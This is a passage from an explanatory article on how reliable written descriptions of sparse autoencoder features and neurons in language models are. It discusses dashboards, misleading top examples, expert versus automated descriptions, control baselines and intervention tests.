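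*Promoted and suppressed tokens*, which Neuronpedia lists as positive and negative logits, are evidence for the effect claim. The software multiplies the feature's direction by the weights of the model's output layer to score every token in the vocabulary. In a model with many layers, this leaves out any effect that passes through later layers. Bricken and colleagues point out that the list can overstate the effect even in a one-layer model. The feature's contribution may be too small to matter, or the feature may be active only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

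Promoted tokens are still a useful check on a description, because the explainer model usually hasn't seen them. Bricken and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude to predict which tokens each feature or neuron would promote, given a description written from activating text. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The descriptions of features therefore helped it predict their outputs, at least in a one-layer model.

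The *test box* runs the model on any text a visitor types and shows the feature's activation on each token. It is the only one of these panels that can show when a feature stays off on text matching its description, but the visitor has to think of the right text to try.

*Steering* lets the visitor strengthen or weaken the feature while the model generates text, which tests claims about the feature's effect more directly than a list of tokens does. Anthropic's pages have a related ablation panel, which underlines the tokens that the model predicted better or worse after the researchers removed the feature.

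A page about one feature is little help in judging the identity claim, because any other features with the same label are on other pages. Most of the students in the pilot by Kerrigan and colleagues wanted to see every feature that was active on a given text. Anthropic published a separate view that shows this for 25 sample texts.

### How top examples mislead

Top-activating examples come from the extreme end of a feature's range. If a feature is active on one token in a thousand, it is active 30,000 times in a sample of 30 million tokens, and a panel of 20 top examples shows fewer than one in a thousand of those activations. In 2026, Parkhamchuk and Payne reported that weaker activations made up more than 98% of the total for the features they studied in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and were much noisier than the clean patterns at the top.

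Kerrigan and colleagues give two examples from a model that classifies news stories. One feature's top examples were nearly all about nuclear weapons, but it was also active, less strongly, on text about troops, threats and international politics. Another seemed to represent the Space Shuttle, but its weaker examples included other spacecraft, Star Trek fans, and the verb "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space.

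Weak activations are so common that ignoring them can miss most of a feature's total effect. Bricken and colleagues argue that strong activations matter most, because a feature's effect on the output scores of their one-layer model is roughly proportional to its activation. But if 98 activations out of 100 have a strength of 1 and the other two have a strength of 5, the weak ones add up to 98 and the strong ones to 10.

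The choice of corpus can also create a misleading pattern. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of neurons in Google's 2018 language model. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and, for each neuron they studied, read the ten sentences from each collection that activated it most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date, and those from novels described characters pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had seen only one collection would have confidently given the neuron a clear label. On average, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

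Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction represents anything in the model. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, and in 82% of the sets for directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues chose at random.

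Within a single collection, the word became either steadily more common or steadily less common as the neuron's activation rose in between 23% and 30% of the word–neuron pairs, but only 1.9% of pairs showed such a trend in all four collections.

These were neurons in an old model, with one activation per sentence, so the figures don't carry over to SAE features, though the risk still applies. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), a later study of neurons, drew its examples from The Pile, a mixture of many smaller datasets. It argues that this makes the illusion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a neuron's top examples could still all come from one part of the mixture. Dashboard users can guard against the illusion by testing the feature on a kind of text missing from the examples.

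The description on the page can suggest a pattern too. A visitor who reads "citrus fruit" and then sees examples with lemon, lime and vinegar will probably treat vinegar as an exception. Without the description, the same visitor might have noticed that all three are sour. People also find patterns without prompting. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences.

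Research on other kinds of machine-learning explanation suggests that short, clear descriptions may make this worse. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) found in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* that people generalise too far from explanations, are overconfident when they misread them, and are more likely to misread the ones that are easiest to understand. A simple precaution is to read the examples and write a description before looking at the dashboard's.

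### Checking one real feature

Bricken and colleagues did an unusually thorough check of a feature they labelled "Arabic script". They chose it because a program can recognise Arabic script from the characters alone, which let them check the label on millions of tokens.

They first looked at the whole range of activation. Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, but the share varied from 25% where it was barely active to 98% where the activation was above 5. Most of the tokens with weak activation were therefore not Arabic, but 25% is still almost 200 times the share of Arabic in the corpus, so even the weak activity was related to the label. When they weighted each token by the strength of its activation, most of the total came from Arabic text.

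Then they looked for Arabic text on which the feature was inactive. It was often inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but another feature was active in exactly those places. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature was usually active only on the second. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activity and the program's output was 0.74.

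A mismatch of this kind isn't always a fault in the feature. A feature for DNA sequences was active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", just before the letters of the sequence began. The model was about to predict those letters, and removing the feature made its predictions of them worse.

For most concepts no simple program exists, so a person or a language model has to write the test texts. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that writes four kinds:

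- texts that should activate the feature if the description is right;
- texts that should not, such as sentences about music videos for a feature that seemed to respond to "video" (these showed that the feature was really about recorded evidence);
- pairs of texts that differ only in the element that is supposed to matter;
- awkward cases designed to break the current description.

Bricken and colleagues then studied the Arabic feature's output. It promoted Arabic characters and the tokens that form the first half of many Arabic characters. When they set the feature to zero throughout a passage, the model became worse at predicting the Arabic tokens and better at predicting a full stop. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value. The model produced text that fitted the feature's label instead of continuing the count.

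The label "Arabic script" passes these tests, but the results support a better description. The feature is mostly active at the end of an Arabic character and promotes tokens that begin another one, so it helps the model continue in Arabic script. Several other features also help with this. The short label is good enough for finding the feature, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether the feature is active on "al-".

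This was a hand-picked feature in a very small model, where effects on the output are easy to calculate. To find out how typical it was, one of the paper's authors rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which, using examples from across the activation range. The ratings covered how well the examples and promoted tokens fitted a single explanation. The median for features was 12, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median for neurons was 0, which means the rater couldn't form a hypothesis. Stronger activations fitted the explanations better than weaker ones.

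Most dashboard checks are much quicker. *ConceptViz* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring features, describes a check in which an expert searched for "plant" and found a Gemma-2 feature with the description "references to plants and plant-related topics". The promoted tokens and top examples were full of "plant", "plants" and "planted". The tool also plots how strongly each text activates the feature against how similar the text's meaning is to the description. One text that activated the feature strongly was not similar at all, and it used "plant" to mean a factory. The expert then typed in new sentences and confirmed that the feature responded to the word itself.

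The expert then steered the feature while the model continued a sentence about a beautiful garden. Strengthening the feature made the text mention more plants, and suppressing it moved the text towards feelings and surroundings. The expert concluded that the feature represents both the word "plant" and its botanical meaning. This is plausible, but a garden was a poor test because the text was likely to mention plants anyway. A sentence about a car company's new building, where "plant" could mean a factory, would have shown whether strengthening the feature makes the model write about botany or just use the word "plant".

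*ConceptViz* also includes an example of checking the identity claim. One feature described as being about superheroes was active on names like Superman and Batman, but so were three others. One of those was also active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or the Monkey King, Sun Wukong. The expert concluded that this feature represents characters from entertainment franchises, while the original represents heroes more generally. A few typed names are weak evidence for this conclusion, but without the comparison a visitor would have had no reason to suspect that the two features overlapped.

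### When experts write the descriptions

Careful inspection should produce better descriptions than a single pass by an explainer model. Parkhamchuk and Payne tested this on Gemma-2-2B.

They first judged machine-written descriptions of the first 50 features in an SAE with 16,000. These came from Delphi, a widely used library by the research group EleutherAI that writes descriptions and runs detection and fuzzing tests. A good description had to cover most of the feature's activity, fit in one or two short sentences, survive attempts to break it, have clear limits, and mention any clear effect on the output. By these criteria, 19 of the 50 (38%) failed:

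- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the input of an output-centric feature, which is one that makes more sense as a prediction about the next token.
- Two were factually wrong. One feature had the description "short substrings" but was really active on tokens ending in "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One took 89 words to list days and times when the pattern was simply time information in formal event announcements.

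Of the 19 failed descriptions, nine (18% of the sample) were wrong or badly incomplete about when the feature is active. Another seven missed what the feature does, though some of them may have been accurate about the input. The remaining three were correct but hard to use. With a sample of 50, the overall failure rate for this SAE could plausibly be between 26% and 52%. The measured rate also depends on the judgement of two people who set the criteria themselves.

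Parkhamchuk and Payne then compared three sets of descriptions for 27 features. Delphi wrote one set, and their agent, which could run its own tests and steer the model, wrote another. Human experts in mechanistic interpretability wrote the third. They used Neuronpedia and could test their own text and steer the model. Both automated methods used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, as their language model, and it also scored all the descriptions.

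| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

(Embedding scores compare the meaning of the description with the meaning of the texts numerically, without asking a model to make a judgement.)

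The summary at the top of their post reports 58% for experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. However, the 58% is the experts' detection score, while the other two figures are overall averages. The experts' overall average is 67.6%, which is still clearly lower, but by 14 to 16 points rather than 24 to 26.

The simplest reading is that the experts wrote worse descriptions. A description is usually judged by how well it lets a reader predict when the feature is active, and theirs didn't do this well. Parkhamchuk and Payne prefer another reading, in which the experts' descriptions were more accurate but received lower scores because of it. They suggest that the experts had looked at weak activations and added qualifications to account for them, and that this extra detail made the scorer's predictions worse.

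One of the features supports them. Delphi described it as "The phrase 'so far'", and that description scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description covered "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and also "to" in "to date". It scored 59%. Everything that fits Delphi's description also fits the experts', so a scorer that applied both correctly should have done almost as well with the longer one. The scorer probably counted any "to" as a match, and nearly every text contains that word. Answering yes every time scores about 50% when half of the texts are active. The extra detail could also have added at most 2.5 points to Delphi's score.

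The problem with feature 11 is different, because the experts described the feature's effect while the test measured how well a description predicts its activation. The experts wrote that it "anticipates the next token being related to applications", and scored 55%. Delphi described the input and scored 85.5%. These scores can't show who was right about the feature's role. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are output-centric, and that every automated method gets these wrong.

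The similar embedding scores also suggest that the experts identified the right subject matter and that the problem arose when the scorer applied their descriptions. But this is weak evidence, because the measure gave all three sets nearly the same score and probably can't distinguish a precise description from a loose one.

Other results support the simpler interpretation. The experts' description of another feature, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative description should score about 50%, so the scorer consistently misinterpreted this one. Parkhamchuk and Payne say the description held up when they tested it by hand, but a dashboard visitor might misinterpret it in the same way as the scorer.

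Language models and people seem to apply ordinary descriptions similarly. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a paper on training SAEs, had three people predict activations for 30 features sampled from two SAEs. Their answers matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores correlated at 0.74. However, the descriptions were machine-written, so the result doesn't show whether people would have handled the experts' qualifications better than Claude Haiku did.

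We therefore can't tell from the 27 features whose descriptions were better. A fairer comparison would use texts on which the descriptions disagree. For example, if the "so far" feature is active on "to date", the experts were right to include that phrase. An ordinary detection test gives such phrases little weight because they are rare, as with the "2001" example in the section on prediction tests.

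Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest, on what they call weak evidence, that the features themselves limit how high scores can go, because many have no clean pattern that a sentence could capture. The best description from any source averaged 91.6% on the five features whose activity was most concentrated on a single token, and 76.7% on the five whose activity was most scattered. This fits the idea that some features are harder to describe, but the experts' low scores don't add to the evidence, since they were well below any such limit. Delphi was below it too, since a simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both Delphi and the agent.

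Having a score as its target affected how the agent worked. It rarely used its steering tool, because evidence about a feature's output doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one feature, it stopped investigating and reworded its description 45 times to gain 2%. As Parkhamchuk and Payne adjusted its instructions, its descriptions became more like Delphi's.

### Do people notice when something is wrong?

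The experts in that comparison were using the tools to investigate, but most visitors to a dashboard just want to learn what a feature means. Evidence about how far people rely on such tools comes mainly from studies of simpler models, such as those that predict a person's income from age, education and occupation.

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a dataset, a model, and one of two popular tools that chart how much each input affects the model's predictions. They had built six common problems into the task. In one, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which caused a spike in predicted income at that age. Only four participants questioned the spike. Another said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided that it made sense. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated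 their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A follow-up survey of 197 people tested whether the content of the charts mattered. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Few people in either group mentioned suspicions.

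Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, later tested whether explanation tools improve understanding. They asked 119 machine-learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model. One group had an ordinary programming notebook, two groups had explanatory charts, and two had interactive dashboards.

| Tool | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
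| Notebook only | 59% | 19.7 minutes |
| Charts (two tools) | 44% and 42% | 3.9 and 4.6 minutes |
| Interactive dashboards (two tools) | 41% and 42% | 3.3 and 4.6 minutes |

People with explanations took between a sixth and a quarter as long as people without them, and got more answers wrong. People found the dashboards harder to use than the charts and did no better with them, although the researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage more careful thought. Those with only a notebook were more likely to read the documentation and write their own code.

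The questions may exaggerate the harm, because each had a wrong answer that looked right on the charts, and the notebook group was less exposed to this problem. But feature dashboards can mislead in the same way when clean top examples support a description that doesn't fit the rest of the feature's activity.

No published study appears to have measured whether people who use feature dashboards reach correct conclusions, or how much they rely on the description. The existing user studies measure usability. The five students who tried SAEfarer gave it an average of 79 out of 100, although some doubted the quality of the features, partly because they couldn't reproduce the features' behaviour with their own text. Twelve computer science students tried the tool in *ConceptViz* and gave its text-testing panel an average of 4.4 out of 5 for helping them check what a feature represents. The data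 scientists in the 2020 study were also confident, but they missed more than half of the problems. Researchers could adapt that study's rearranged labels by giving some dashboard users the description of a different feature and counting how many notice.

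## Control comparisons: would another feature, or a random one, score as well?

A score supports a claim only if it would have been lower had the claim been false. In a control, researchers measure the score in a case where they know the claim is false. For example, they could deliberately give people the wrong feature's description.

Suppose 90 out of 100 features that a model learned have descriptions that score above 0.8. If only 5 out of 100 meaningless directions also have descriptions that score above 0.8, someone who initially thought the two kinds were equally likely should be about 95% sure that a feature with such a score was learned (90/95). If 88 of the meaningless directions score that high, the same person should go from 50% to 50.6% sure (90/178).

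Detection and fuzzing tests already include a control that assigns descriptions to features at random. Those descriptions did little better than guessing, so a real description fits its own feature better than an unrelated one would. People usually want to conclude more, such as that the description distinguishes this feature from similar ones, or that the model learned the concept at all. Those conclusions need different controls.

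### Many features with the same label

The identity claim needs a comparison with other features. McCann made a simple one by counting repeated labels among the 722 features that specialists had labelled by hand, which come from SAEs for two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The specialists used only 235 different labels. Of the 722 features, 129 have a unique label and the other 593 (82.1%) share theirs with at least one other feature, which McCann calls *descriptive collision*.

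The cost of a collision can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the number of candidates, so picking out one feature from 722 takes log₂ 722, or 9.50 bits. If $n$ features share a label, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ $n$ bits. The average over all features is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a}{722} \log_2 n_a \approx 2.85$$

where $n_a$ is the number of features with label $a$. A unique label leaves nothing to find out, while "plural nouns", the label for 101 features, leaves 6.66 bits. On average, a label supplies 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of what the reader needs. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely features (2^2.85 ≈ 7.2). "Plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

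McCann also gives a mean of 3.07 features per label (722/235), which understates the problem because it weights every label equally, and more than half of the labels belong to a single feature. Picking a feature at random is much more likely to turn up a widely shared label than picking a label at random. The counts for the 15 most common labels alone show that the average feature is in a group of more than 20 with the same label.

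These figures may not be typical of SAE features. Thirteen of those 15 labels are about singular or plural words, an area of grammar where collisions are especially likely. (The total is also slightly uncertain, because the paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747.) Humans wrote the labels, which average about three words. McCann expects machine-written descriptions to collide at least as often, but hasn't measured this. Longer descriptions will rarely match word for word, but "references to plants" and "plant-related topics" could still describe the same set of features.

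A shared label can also be true of every feature that has it. All 101 "plural nouns" features may well be active on plural nouns, and a model may need that information in several places. The features come from 18 layers, so even a reader who knew the layer would have five or six candidates on average. The specialists noted some differences that the label omits. They mentioned "algebra contexts", "scientific contexts" and "multiple languages", and said that some of the features predict particular words such as "are".

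### Testing a description against its neighbours

Detection scores can't reveal a collision. If two features have the same description and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score, even if they differ on other text. McCann proposes *discrimination scoring*, which tests a description against the features most likely to be confused with it:

1. Find the features whose activity is most similar to that of the feature being tested, for example the top eight. Similarity is the number of texts on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is active.
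2. For each of these neighbours, collect several pairs of texts. One text in each pair activates only the feature being tested, and the other activates only the neighbour.
3. Give a judge model the description and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
4. Calculate the share of pairs in which the judge gives the higher probability to the correct text.

Suppose one feature is active on lemons and another on limes, and both are described as "citrus fruit". Each could get a nearly perfect detection score, because random texts rarely mention citrus. In a discrimination test, the judge would have no reason to prefer "a slice of lemon" to "squeeze in the lime", so the score would be about 0.5. If the first feature were described as "lemons" instead, its score would be close to 1.

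The expert using *ConceptViz* did much the same by hand when comparing several superhero features. Each text in McCann's test comes from a specific rival feature, unlike the harder texts that Ma and colleagues use. McCann estimates that with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the test would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. McCann's paper defines the method but reports no scores from it.

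Discrimination scoring needs texts that activate one of two features but not the other, so it can't separate features that are active in the same places but affect the output differently.

McCann also suggests a simpler correction, dividing a detection score by the number of features with the same description. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. This seems too crude, because an explainer model could avoid the penalty by changing a word in each description without making any of them more informative.

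### Descriptions of a model that has learned nothing

People often take a well-scored description as evidence that the model has learned the concept. The natural control is a model that hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

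- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with its actual starting weights, from before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the average and spread of each original set of weights;
- the same randomised model, but with the trained *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input and output;
- a noise control, which was the trained model with new random numbers for each token every time it occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation.

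They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them in a fuzzing test. The score was the chance that it would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across the layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. Detection scores showed the same pattern. The result also held for SAEs trained on ten times as much text, in the two models where Heap and colleagues checked. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored somewhat worse than the trained ones, which may be why Bricken and colleagues could tell trained and random one-layer models apart by their scores.

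A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it processes each word consistently. The word "trainers" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and the random weights scramble those numbers in much the same way each time. An SAE can then find a direction for "trainers", and a scorer who is told about the word can predict when the feature will be active. The noise control removes this consistency, which is why its scores collapse.

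Some of the descriptions suggest that the random networks represented much more than this. In the version with its starting weights, one feature's top examples were all of the word "trainers", which meant tennis coaches in some and running shoes in others. The explainer described the feature partly as nouns for people who train others, although the network had learned nothing about coaching. In a fully randomised model, a feature active on "Christian" responded to Hans Christian Andersen as well as to Christian leaders. Its description mentioned religion, which that network had learned nothing about either.

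Heap and colleagues found a difference between the models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity in a feature's top examples that falls on token $t$, the spread, or entropy, is

$$-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

This entropy is 0 if all the activity is on one token and 3 if it is spread equally over eight. It increased in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the randomised models, so most of their features were probably responding to one word or a few. Features in the random models tended to have worse-scoring descriptions when their entropy was higher. The trained model also had features that were active on many different tokens and still had good descriptions. A high score is therefore better evidence of learning when the feature responds to many different words. But entropy is only a rough guide to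 how abstract a feature is, and the noise control had the highest entropy of all.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, because the score may reflect simple structure in the text that random weights preserve. In small artificial examples, they found some evidence that a random network can also strengthen this structure, but they left open whether preserving or strengthening it matters more in language models. They don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features.

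Many of the random models' descriptions may be accurate activation claims. For example, a feature in a random network can be active on "small", as described. The effect claim is different because the network's predictions are useless, so the feature can't have a useful role in producing them. Detection and fuzzing scores can't show this difference.

### Partly random autoencoders

A further control keeps the trained language model and makes part of the SAE random. The random part is either the *encoder*, the weights that switch features on, or the *decoder*, the directions that features add to the reconstruction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

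- *Frozen decoder*: the directions stay at random values, while training adjusts the encoder.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: training can adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)
- *Frozen encoder*: the weights that determine what activates each feature stay random, while training adjusts the activation thresholds and the directions.

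Interpretability was measured by having GPT-4o mini describe 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then complete a detection test on 50 active and 50 random inactive texts per feature. In the paper's main comparison, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones scored 0.90.

The other tests don't use written descriptions. *Variance explained* measures how well the SAE rebuilds the model's activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. *Concept finding* measures how accurately the best single feature separates texts with and without a concept such as positive sentiment, where guessing scores 0.50. *Causal editing* replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now puts Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. These are the results for one SAE design on a middle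 layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Concept finding | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The baselines match fully trained SAEs, according to the paper's summary, but no single baseline does so on every test. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on causal editing, while the frozen decoder had the best restricted score on concept finding, 0.69. Across three combinations of model and layer, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for concept finding and 20 of 30 for causal editing. The interpretability scores come from a single training run, so it's hard to tell how much a gap of two or three points means.

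A more basic objection is that these SAEs still learn a great deal. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction can still turn by 37 degrees. It can then have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept unrelated to the starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far more than chance would produce. If several features turn towards the same concept, their random parts will tend to cancel when the SAE adds them together.

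*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* calculates that an arbitrary concept has almost no chance of lying within 37 degrees of any of the 73,728 starting directions. A soft-frozen feature is therefore very unlikely to match the concept exactly, but it can still learn to represent the concept partly. Stricter limits leave less room for this. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of 18 degrees, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the concept finding score from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial learning doesn't fully explain the scores.

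The objection is stronger for description scores. A detection test depends only on when a feature is active, and training can adjust this in both decoder versions. Even if a frozen decoder adds a random direction to the reconstruction whenever the text mentions lemons, "lemons" still correctly describes when the feature is active. So the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.88 in one design, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE, is weak evidence that detection scores reward meaningless features.

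The frozen encoder is a much better control for the activation claim, and it did far worse. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Still, 30% is a lot for features whose activity depends on random weights. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, it would mean about 22,000 fairly well-described ones. Annotators in the BERT study found that the texts that most strongly activate a random direction often have something in common. A score of 0.75 for a single feature is therefore weak evidence that SAE training found something special.

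### When researchers know the true features

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to compare with an SAE's. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* therefore tests SAEs on artificial data, where the true features are known. The researchers generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them to make each artificial activation. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, and counted how many true directions had a close match in the SAE's dictionary.

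When every true feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. One of them, BatchTopK, found three out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them, so the task was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and a fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

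An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that mostly don't match the true ones. A description could predict the activity of one of these directions even though the direction played no part in generating the data. Real models may behave differently, because the artificial features occurred independently, whereas concepts in real text tend to occur together. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its restricted versions again came close to the fully trained one.

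### Comparing features with neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too hard to describe, so neurons are an important comparison. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 ratings strongly favoured features, but several studies in 2026 have reopened the question. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used neurons to trace a model's computations.

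In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata bases this on "preliminary audits" and warns that the estimate depends on how many weak activations an audit includes and on what counts as one thing.

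One neuron, for example, first detected "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as related growth, and each meaning is clearly connected to the next. But an auditor willing to look for such connections will find them in many places. The 90% figure would be much more informative alongside the percentage of random directions that pass the same audit.

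A companion study of another Qwen model, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of what neurons do. It also tests written descriptions more directly. An agent ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which then had to pass three tests:

- A judge used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
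- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations. Putting these back in place of the real ones recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Like other scores on random text, the 95% figure is limited because such text rarely includes near misses. The replacement test is more demanding, because errors in the predicted activations affect the model's output. It shows that the predictions are accurate enough to replace much of the neuron's real activity, at least when the neuron is strongly active. The descriptions could still be wrong about the neuron's effect, because the model's own weights determine what the simulated activation does.

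Tigges and colleagues justify focusing on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. When they set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, and one shared group processes every token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the test left the shared group untouched, so the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%.

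inneratom-ai also measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. Within the same limit on prediction error, the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, a complete account of how the largest model produced one token would be very long.

The same reply includes a control for how selective the neurons look. A neuron may look specialised because the router has already sorted the tokens that reach it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent specialisation came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the router depends much less on which token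 it receives. inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model, and plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

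One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix two unrelated subjects if you look only at the text that activates it, but its output is the same for both. An existing automated description, based only on that input, doesn't mention "John", which is the one thing the two cases have in common.

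The 90% and 1% figures therefore measure different things. A neuron could have two unrelated functions in different contexts without adding two unrelated concepts at once. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement about whether units have single meanings comes from using different criteria. A unit may respond to a coherent set of texts, have a short description, or play a single causal role, and it can meet one of these criteria while failing another.

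Puri and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison because they described neurons and SAE features with the same method. The neuron descriptions did about as well as the feature descriptions on tests of input, but changing a single neuron almost never made the described concept more common in the output. This fits another finding by Shone and Dunlap, that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

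Neurons can do better when researchers choose them partly for their output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using their top examples, their automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained steering methods.

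## Intervention tests: does changing the feature have the effect the description implies?

Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer. They labelled one group of active features "Texas", then ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching group for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and switched on the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

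This supports the effect claim for both labels. The prompt was the same, so the new answer must have come from the change to the features. If the "Texas" features had only tended to be active on text about Texas, and later layers had not used them, the change would not have led the model to name the capital of California.

An *intervention* changes a feature's activation while the model runs, so that researchers can measure what happens to the output. In the notation of the first section, it replaces the model's activation $x$ with

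$$x' = x + (c_i' - c_i)\,d_i$$

where $c_i$ is the feature's real activation and $c_i'$ is the value the researchers choose. *Ablation* sets $c_i'$ to zero. *Steering* raises it, or pushes it below zero to suppress the feature more strongly. *Swapping* uses the value from another prompt or, as in the Texas case, suppresses one group of features and activates another.

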